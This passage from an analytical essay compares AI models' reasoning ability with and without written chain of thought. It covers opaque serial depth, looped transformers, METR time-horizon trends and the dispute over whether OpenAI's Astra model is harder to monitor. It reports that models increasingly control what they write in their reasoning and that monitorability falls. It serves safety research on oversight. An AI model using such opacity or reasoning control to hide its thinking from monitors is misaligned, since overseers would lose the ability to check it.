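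Some evidence from outside OpenAI supports this. Qwen-2.5-7B beat the far larger PaLM on GSM8K without chain of thought, so size can't explain the difference. Karmim and colleagues' small models learned to chain facts only after a change in their training text.

However, a link between perplexity and no-CoT scores can't show what raised the scores, because more data, more parameters and more layers all lower perplexity. Two models with the same perplexity could also differ in no-CoT ability because one has more layers. Comparing models from different developers is even harder, since perplexity depends on the test text and on how each model splits text into tokens.

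### More layers

Extra layers let a network carry out more dependent steps before it has to output a token. Experiments with open-weight models in the 43-benchmark study suggested that 1.3 times as many layers are enough to double the no-CoT horizon. The study describes this number as uncertain because the experiments had several confounders.

Developers have added layers slowly. Redwood Research found that the depth of open-weight models grows roughly with the fourth root of their active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token. On that trend, if training budgets keep growing fivefold a year, depth would grow about 22% a year and double every three to four years.

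In a September statement quoted by Redwood Research, Pachocki said that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. At 1.3 times the layers per doubling of the horizon, twice the depth would produce about 2.6 doublings. In competition mathematics, the horizon doubled five or six times, from half a minute for GPT-4 to 15 to 31 minutes for Astra. Depth therefore explains at most about half of those doublings, even if Astra is twice as deep as GPT-4.

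### How recurrent depth works

A developer can also get more depth by running the same layers more than once, as looped transformers do. Suppose a 60-layer network loops its middle 20 layers, and has to name the element whose atomic number is Nikola Tesla's age at death. With invented layer numbers, it might go like this:

1. Layers 1 to 20 turn the question into internal numbers.
2. Layers 21 to 40 run for the first time. At layer 38, the network finds that Tesla died at 86.
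3. The output of layer 40 goes back into layer 21, taking the 86 with it. The network writes nothing down.
4. Layers 21 to 40 run again. Layer 25 helps to look up elements, and it now has 86 to work with, so the network finds radon.
5. After a set number of rounds, layers 41 to 60 turn the result into a prediction for the next token.

In a standard network, the 86 would appear at layer 38, too late for layer 25 to use.

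Looping through the same layers needs fewer parameters than adding new ones, though each extra round takes about as much computation as running the same number of new layers. A developer can also add rounds without building a larger network. But the loop ends each time the model produces a token, so the number of rounds limits how much unwritten work can go into that token.

OpenAI's Astra is a looped transformer that still writes a chain of thought before its answer. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*, describes the final answer as the only readable output of a looped transformer, which is too strong for Astra. The machine-learning writer Raschka points out that reusing layers doesn't suppress written reasoning. It adds computation before the next token, as ordinary layers do, and the model may then need to write fewer steps. A larger standard model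 would have the same effect.

### Opaque serial depth

The number of layers is a poor way to compare such different designs, because it isn't always clear what counts as a layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposed a more precise measure, opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no readable text.

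To calculate depth, the Google DeepMind team breaks a network down into elementary steps. Each step combines two numbers, for example by adding them, or applies a function to one number. Steps that can run at the same time count as one. Adding four numbers therefore has a depth of 2, because the network can add two pairs at once and then add the results. Adding n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

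One of the team's examples is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- The first layer multiplies the input by four weights and applies a function to each result, for a depth of 2.
- The second layer multiplies (1), adds four numbers (2) and applies a function (1), for a depth of 4.
- The output multiplies (1) and adds four numbers (2), for a depth of 3.

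The total is 9. Now suppose that the network runs its second layer three times, feeding the output back in each time. The depth becomes 2 + 3 × 4 + 3 = 17. A standard network can reach the same depth with three different layers in the middle, but it needs more weights:

| Network | Weights | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Second layer runs once | 24 | 9 |
| Second layer runs three times | 24 | 17 |
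| Three different middle layers | 56 | 17 |

For a full-sized standard transformer, Redwood Research gives an approximate formula, using a slightly different way of counting steps:

depth = layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ text length + 17)

Width is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token, and both logarithms are rounded up. For a network with 60 layers and a width of 8,192 processing a text of 131,072 tokens, the bracket is 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 and the depth is 60 × 86 = 5,160. If the network runs its middle 20 layers four times, it makes 120 layer runs for each token, which doubles the depth to 10,320, the same as a standard network with 120 layers.

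Writing a chain of thought doesn't raise the opaque depth. If the 60-layer network writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, its whole computation can be a thousand times as long, but any part longer than 5,160 steps passes through text that a monitor can read. If the network instead fed its internal state back into the first layer 1,000 times without writing anything, the opaque depth would be over five million. Looping only a few times would raise it far less. Some research models already reason by feeding back their internal state on a small scale.

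Opaque serial depth is a bound on what a model could do without writing, but the model may leave most of that depth unused or use it for something trivial. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, has an unusually high depth because each layer repeatedly rescales a set of 16 numbers. Redwood Research regards this high score as a flaw in the measure, because the rescaling uses nothing the model has learned and can't be hidden reasoning.

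The published figures are also upper bounds on the depth itself, because finding the shortest possible chain for a large network is too hard. Brown-Cohen and colleagues got 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B, Google's small open model, while Redwood Research got 1,954 using more permissive rules, so figures from the two methods are not comparable.

A model with low depth may still write reasoning that people can't understand. Redwood Research counts a chain of thought as text even if ordinary training garbles it, so that developers can calculate depth before they train a model. The measure can therefore help developers decide which designs to build, but they still have to test whether people can understand the finished model's reasoning.

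### Training on written reasoning

Reinforcement learning on long chains of thought could also improve no-CoT answers. A model that has practised thousands of solutions may learn to recognise a good method sooner, or to do two familiar steps at once. Researchers have also trained models directly to do several previously written steps in one forward pass. Such training can improve a model's no-CoT ability without increasing its opaque depth.

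There is little evidence that ordinary reasoning training raises the no-CoT baseline. Nobody appears to have published a leading model's no-CoT scores from before and after such training. On Greenblatt's competition problems, GPT-5.1, a reasoning model, scored only one or two points higher than GPT-4o, which isn't one. Reasoning training might have helped GPT-5.1 in a way the test missed, since a model trained to reason first may do badly when it has to answer immediately. Still, the comparison suggests that the effect isn't large or automatic.

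The earlier paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, found that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not make models materially harder to monitor. It also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model's ability and be easier to monitor. This fits the idea that larger models do more of their reasoning within their layers, although the study measured what monitors could detect, not how well models answer without CoT.

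### The dispute over Astra

The Information, a technology news site, reported just before Astra's release that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in the model. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited its use of the technique so that the model's reasoning would stay legible. Pachocki expected monitoring to get harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes." In his essay three days after the release, he attributed this to better pretraining, models' growing ability to manipulate their own reasoning, and the way that reasoning now mixes with tool use and communication, which developers have to supervise. He didn't mention recurrent depth in the essay.

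OpenAI says looping had little effect on Astra's monitorability. Critics reply that gains in capability alone don't explain such a large drop in monitorability. Astra's no-CoT horizon was far above the earlier trend, and one known design change would be expected to raise it.

The size of the jump from Sol to Astra is compatible with the critics' view. Redwood Research thinks it possible that Astra has two or three times the depth of OpenAI's previous best models, which may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If each doubling of the horizon takes 1.3 times as many layers, that added depth would produce 2.6 to 4.2 doublings. AISI's figures for Sol and Astra differ by 3.1 doublings, so extra depth could account for most of the jump between them, though not for the whole rise since GPT-4. This estimate favors the critics, because reused layers share the same weights and probably add less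 than new ones.

Extra depth should help most with long chains of dependent steps, but Astra's scores only partly fit this prediction. Astra did far better than GPT-5.5 on n-hop look-ups, but only slightly better on Sudoku, which also needs many dependent steps. It also did much better on graduate-level science questions. Sudoku may need more depth than Astra has, while the gains in science look more like the result of better pretraining.

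The critics' other argument concerns Astra's control over what it writes in its chain of thought. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that this control fell with more training after pretraining, but Korbak said it rose during Astra's reinforcement learning. Astra's chains of thought are shorter than Sol's, and short ones are easier to control, but length doesn't fully explain Astra's greater control. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, OpenAI found that Astra followed instructions about its reasoning 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. This is good evidence that something besides the amount of training changed, but it isn't evidence for looping in particular.

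OpenAI attributes most of the drop in monitorability under ordinary conditions to Astra's shorter, less informative chains of thought and its reduced need to put its reasoning into words. Both better pretraining and extra depth would reduce that need. OpenAI's statement that the looped design had little effect is also hard to reconcile with its use of no-CoT ability as a proxy for monitorability, unless looping contributed little to that ability. OpenAI could test how much looping contributes by training two smaller models that differ only in whether they loop, and publishing their no-CoT scores.

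Astra improved on many kinds of task, so better pretraining probably explains much of the gain, and looping probably explains some of the rest. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying looping and taking it further. Even a single doubling of depth through looping equals three or four years of growth at the rate Redwood Research projects for standard transformers.

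## Is the gap to reasoning-enabled performance widening?

Better pretraining and extra layers improve a model's answers both with and without written reasoning, so the gap isn't necessarily closing when no-CoT performance rises. The gap in time horizons widened between 2023 and late 2025 because with-CoT horizons doubled about twice as fast as no-CoT horizons. The percentage-point gap on a fixed test often narrowed, however, because with-CoT scores were already close to 100%. GPT-6 Astra has probably interrupted the widening in time horizons, but nobody has published the data needed to confirm that.

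### The cases side by side

| Task | First no-CoT result | Latest no-CoT result | With-CoT result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K word problems | PaLM (2022): 17.9% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024): 64.6% | 56.9% and 95.8%, same models |
| Two-hop questions, filtered for shortcuts | GPT-4o (2024): 7.6% | – | 92.8%, same model |
| Two-hop questions, linked by numbers | GPT-4 (2023): 9.7% | Gemini 3 Pro (2025): 60% | Claude Opus 4.5: 96.8%, all chain lengths |
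| Competition mathematics, Greenblatt's problems | GPT-4 (2023): 16.6% | Astra (2026): 77% | Claude Opus 4.5: 90.6% |
| Competition mathematics, AISI's problems | GPT-5.6 Sol (2026): 3.6 min | Astra (2026): 30.9 min | – |
| 43-benchmark suite | GPT-2 (2019), about seven doublings ago | GPT-5.5 (2026): 3 min; Astra: probably 15–40 min | – |
| METR's software tasks | – | – | GPT-4: 3.5 min; Claude Opus 4.5: 5.3 hours; Astra: about a work week |

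Only GSM8K has scores with and without written reasoning for the same models at two dates, and those scores end in 2024. The filtered two-hop questions and Greenblatt's mathematics problems each have both scores for one model, so they show the size of the gap at one time but not a trend. Percentages from different rows aren't comparable because the questions differ in difficulty. The two sets of competition problems are similar enough for a rough comparison of horizons.

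The last two rows cover the longest periods, but each has results for only one condition. Any estimate of how the ratio of horizons has changed since 2019 therefore has to combine no-CoT results on short questions and with-CoT results on software projects.

### METR's horizons with written reasoning

METR tests models as agents that write out their reasoning, run commands and read the results. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster in 2024. In January 2026, METR revised its estimates after enlarging the test suite from 170 to 228 tasks.

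| Period | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure barely moved, partly because METR reused the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them. The recent trend became steeper because older models did worse on the new suite and newer ones did better. The first GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

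The doubling times are more robust than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, including failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while counting the failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would also distort the doubling time.

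Time horizons grew quickly in 2026, but the estimates became much less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Since May, METR has warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

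*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarises METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using figures from The Information. Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months (110 days). The new suite includes longer tasks than the old one. These figures are second-hand and rounded, so calculations based on them are rough.

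### How fast the ratio grows

If the with-CoT horizon doubles every W days and the no-CoT horizon every N days, the with-CoT horizon gains 1/W − 1/N doublings on the other each day. The ratio between them therefore doubles every

1 / (1/W − 1/N) = W × N / (N − W) days

Ward and colleagues compare their 373 days with a with-CoT doubling time of 182 days. That gives 182 × 373 / 191, or about 355 days, so the ratio doubles roughly once a year. Other published figures give different answers:

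| With-CoT doubling time | No-CoT doubling time | The ratio doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| 182 days | 373 days | 355 days |
| 196 days (METR, since 2019) | 373 days | 413 days |
| 212 days (seven months) | 373 days | 491 days |
| 131 days (METR, since 2023) | 373 days | 202 days |
| 182 days | 691 days (slow end of the interval) | 247 days |
| 182 days | 167 days (fast end of the interval) | never; it halves about every 5.5 years |

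The fourth row is the least reliable because it combines a with-CoT trend that starts in 2023 with a no-CoT trend that starts in 2019. The last row means the broad suite alone can't rule out a shrinking ratio.

The case that the gap is widening is stronger when both horizons come from the same models. Five models have both a with-CoT horizon from METR and a score on Greenblatt's competition problems. I converted the scores into no-CoT horizons using the same rough method as before.

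| Model | Released | No-CoT, mathematics | With-CoT, software | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.5 min | 3.5 min | 7 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.6 min | 5 min | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1.1 min | 60 min | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.3 min | 101 min | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 3.5 min | 320 min | 91 |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the ratio rose 13-fold in 32 months, doubling about every 266 days. METR's intervals are wide, but even if GPT-4's with-CoT horizon were at the top of its interval (6.9 minutes) and Opus 4.5's at the bottom (170 minutes), the ratio would still have more than tripled. GPT-4's no-CoT horizon is also uncertain. If the true figure were lower, GPT-4's ratio would be higher and the rise smaller.

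The ratio grew unevenly. It hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then jumped with Sonnet 3.7, the first model in the table with a reasoning mode. That fits Ward and colleagues' explanation that the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most later gains came from written reasoning. But developers were also training models to use tools in those years, and better tool use would lengthen a software horizon without improving the model's reasoning.

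### Software projects and short questions

A software agent can run a program, see an error message and try again, so METR's horizon reflects written reasoning, tool use and feedback together. A one-word answer to a contest problem involves none of them. Some of the 91-fold ratio for Opus 4.5 comes from tools, and measuring how much would require running METR's tasks with reasoning blocked and tools allowed.

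The human times are also for different groups of people. METR mostly timed software, machine-learning and security professionals who were new to the code they worked on. Greenblatt's times are a model's estimates for strong high-school students. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as large as the differences between METR's participants would move the software horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would change every ratio in the table by the same factor, so the ratio of 91 is much less reliable than the 13-fold rise.

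Horizons also depend heavily on subject matter. METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. Dividing a no-CoT horizon for mathematics by a with-CoT horizon for another subject could easily give a ratio ten times higher or lower than the ones here.

Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly get harder for AI systems as their length goes from 2 to 30 minutes, so the rise may be exaggerated. GPT-4's with-CoT horizon of 3.5 minutes was near the bottom of that range and Sonnet 3.7's was above it, so about three of the four doublings between them may have required little improvement. The rise from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.5 avoids this problem, since both had with-CoT horizons of an hour or more. The ratio went from 55 to 91 in those nine months, so the gap was still widening, but more slowly.

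The gap also looks smaller at a 50% success rate than it would at a higher one. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, the fit with ten imaginary benchmarks gives Astra a 50% horizon of 18.7 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 1.5 minutes, about 12 times shorter. For METR's software agents, the 80% horizon is only four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If that also holds for Astra as an agent, the ratio of its agent horizon to its no-CoT horizon is two to three times as large at 80% as at 50%. The difference could be larger still, because METR found that fitting other reasonable curves raises the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%.

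### Fixed tests and the ceiling

Every model answered the same GSM8K questions with and without CoT, which avoids the mismatch between tasks. The odds ratio in the last column is the odds of a correct answer with CoT divided by the odds without it.

| Model | No-CoT | With-CoT | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 540 billion (2022) | 17.9% | 56.9% | 39 | 6 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 53.3% | 95.4% | 42 | 18 |
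| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 64.6% | 95.8% | 31 | 12 |

From PaLM to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap shrank by 8 points while the odds ratio doubled. The odds ratio is closer to what the horizons measure. On the logistic curve behind the 50% horizon, the logarithm of the odds is b(log₂ h − log₂ t). Subtracting the no-CoT version from the with-CoT version removes t, the length of the problem:

ln(odds ratio) = b × log₂(with-CoT horizon / no-CoT horizon)

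This assumes that the slope b is the same in both conditions. If so, a higher odds ratio on the same test means a higher ratio of horizons, and the gap widened after 2022 on GSM8K, as it did in the software comparison.

The odds ratio stops being useful when a model gets nearly everything right. Up to 2% of the GSM8K problems may have errors, which could account for almost half of the 4.2% that Claude still got wrong. The same problem affects Greenblatt's competition set, where Opus 4.5 scored 45.2% without CoT and 90.6% with it. The same rough conversion as before puts the with-CoT horizon at about 18 times the no-CoT one, or 32 times if 4% of the problems have wrong reference answers and the model was marked wrong on all of them.

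Even so, both factors are well below the 91 from the software comparison. Part of the difference is because software agents have tools and feedback, and part is because it is hard to measure a long horizon with problems that take students a few minutes.

The newest models score high enough without CoT to limit the possible gap in points. A model that scores 84% without CoT can gain at most 16 points from reasoning.

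| Test | GPT-5.5, no-CoT | Largest possible gap | Astra, no-CoT | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM1K word problems | 84% | 16 points | 97% | 3 points |
| GPQA Diamond science questions | 64% | 36 points | 89% | 11 points |
| Greenblatt's competition problems | 39% | 61 points | 77% | 23 points |

Opus 4.5's gap on the competition problems was 45 points, so Astra's must be at least 22 points smaller. On tests like these, the gap in points is closing. This helps predict whether a model needs written reasoning for questions of this difficulty, but it doesn't mean that written reasoning has become less useful on harder ones.

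### The same model with reasoning on and off

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 test the same model in two modes, but usually don't enforce a true no-CoT condition. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren et al., 2026) tested four models on 80 competition mathematics problems and on 100 questions each from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming). The scores below are with reasoning off and with reasoning at high effort. Astra's reasoning can't be turned off.

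| Test | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, off | 72.5% | 42.5% | 25.0% | – |
| Mathematics, on | 86.3% | 77.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, off | 24% | 17% | 13% | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam, on | 33% | 21% | 25% | 35% |
| LiveCodeBench, off | 58% | 52% | 47% | – |
| LiveCodeBench, on | 83% | 77% | 90% | 92% |

In mathematics, reasoning mode added 72.5 points for Sol but only 13.8 for Opus 4.8. With the mode off, Opus 4.8 probably still wrote out its working in the reply, so its score doesn't show that it can solve most contest problems without written reasoning. Opus 4.5 got only 45% of Greenblatt's problems right when it had to answer at once, and many of those problems came from a middle-school contest, while Luo and colleagues took theirs from HMMT and another hard collection. Sol's 25% with the mode off may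 be closer to a no-CoT score, since AISI measured its no-CoT horizon at only 3.6 minutes. The two gaps could differ mainly because the models behave differently when the mode is off.

The programming scores are even further from a no-CoT measurement, because the answers are long.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) used a similar switch on the American law school admission test. The study covers 1,037 questions from ten older tests and 77 from an April 2025 test that came out after the models' training data ended.

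| Model | Older tests, off | Older tests, on | April 2025 test, off | April 2025 test, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.5% | 98.8% | 93.5% | 98.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 95.4% | 97.9% | 90.9% | 98.7% |

The gaps on the older tests are only about three points, but the lower scores are above 95%, which leaves little room for a larger gap. GPT-5 still made far fewer errors with reasoning on, missing about 12 of the older questions compared with about 47 with it off. Ku's basic prompt simply asked for the answer, so both models could have written out their reasoning in the reply. If they did, their scores without CoT would be lower than reported and the true gap would be larger.

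None of these comparisons shows a trend. Each covers models from a short period, and models behave differently when their reasoning mode is off. Scores with reasoning off could rise over time just because newer models write more in their replies.

### Where written reasoning helps most

The size of the gap has always depended on the task. In *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), Sprague and colleagues analyzed more than 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. They found that written steps help mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, written steps made almost no difference unless the question or the model's answer contained an equals sign.

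Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, revisited the question with newer models on graduate-level science problems. Asking for step-by-step thinking brought small average gains for models without a reasoning mode. It brought little or no gain for reasoning models and made them take longer to answer. The comparison was largely between two amounts of written reasoning, because reasoning models already think before they reply and many other models write out steps by default. The results therefore mainly show that models no longer need to be asked for CoT, although they are sometimes read as evidence that models no longer need it.

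Ku's results show the same difference between kinds of task. On the older tests, turning reasoning on raised Opus 4's score by 3.9 points on logical reasoning questions and by 0.2 points on reading comprehension. GPT-5's gains were more even, at 3.8 and 2.7 points. In Luo and colleagues' tests, every model gained less on Humanity's Last Exam than on mathematics or programming. Many of the exam's questions depend on specialist knowledge that a model can't gain by thinking longer.

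Written steps can also lower a score. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models written descriptions of rooms and asked about the objects in them. They used either a direct prompt or one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The hardest questions required the model to imagine the room from another viewpoint. On the English versions of these questions, step-by-step reasoning raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10% to 43% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 16 points.

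Some of the losses in that study have little to do with reasoning. When models had to produce a map of the room in a strict data format, 70% of Mistral-7B's replies were valid with the direct prompt, but only 7% were valid with the step-by-step prompt. Pan and colleagues suggest that the reasoning used up space needed for the answer. They did not test models in a native reasoning mode, so the losses may not occur in the systems for which the gap matters most.

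The average gap across many tests depends heavily on which tests are included, because the gap is small and stable in reading comprehension but large in mathematics, where it has changed a lot since 2022.

### Whether Astra reversed the trend

Astra's with-CoT horizon on software is about one work week, or 2,400 minutes if a week is 40 hours. Dividing this by AISI's no-CoT horizon for mathematics, 30.9 minutes, gives a ratio of 78. Using the outside team's direct fit of 15.2 minutes gives 158. Opus 4.5's ratio was 91 nine months earlier. If the ratio had kept growing at its pace from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, it would have reached about 190 by Astra's release.

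So the ratio either fell slightly or rose more slowly than before. It's unclear which, because the two no-CoT estimates differ by a factor of two and the work week is a rounded figure.

The comparison with Sol suggests more clearly that the gap is narrowing. On AISI's problems, the no-CoT horizon grew 8.6-fold from Sol to Astra, which probably came out less than half a year apart. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the with-CoT horizon would have grown about 3.2-fold in half a year, so the ratio of with-CoT to no-CoT horizons would have fallen by almost two-thirds. Even if Astra's true no-CoT horizon is 15 minutes, the ratio would have fallen by about a quarter.

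This calculation assumes that Astra's with-CoT horizon followed the general trend. Astra may have been well above the trend in both conditions, and Faisal doesn't report the with-CoT horizon for Sol that would settle this. Luo and colleagues' mathematics scores can't help, because Sol and Astra both got 97.5% with reasoning on. That test would fully show an improvement in Astra's unwritten reasoning but not one in its written reasoning.

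Results on the broad suite suggest a similar change but are harder to interpret. From GPT-5.5 to Astra, the no-CoT horizon rose from 3 minutes to about 19 with the imaginary benchmarks, or to 9.2 minutes if the fit leaves out the benchmarks that Astra had nearly mastered. The higher estimate implies clearly faster growth than METR's recent with-CoT trend, and the lower one only slightly faster growth. In May, METR's page listed GPT-5.5 among the models without a with-CoT horizon, so even the starting ratio between the with-CoT and no-CoT horizons is unknown.

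We can't tell from a single model whether the gap will keep narrowing. If recurrent depth caused much of Astra's jump, the drop in the ratio may have been a one-time change, and the ratio could start rising again as developers improve written reasoning and tool use. If the jump came mostly from better pretraining, later models might make similar jumps. If the with-CoT horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the no-CoT horizon on AISI's problems would have to rise from 30.9 minutes in September 2026 to about two hours by April 2027 to keep the gap from widening again.

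A proper test would run Sol, Astra and their successors on the same questions with and without CoT. The questions would need short answers, so that a model could respond at once, but some would have to take a person several days, so that models with CoT would still fail many of them. Hard mathematics problems with numerical answers would work, but Ward and colleagues' current suite would be too easy. OpenAI would also have to give testers a way to turn Astra's reasoning off completely, or run that part of the test itself.
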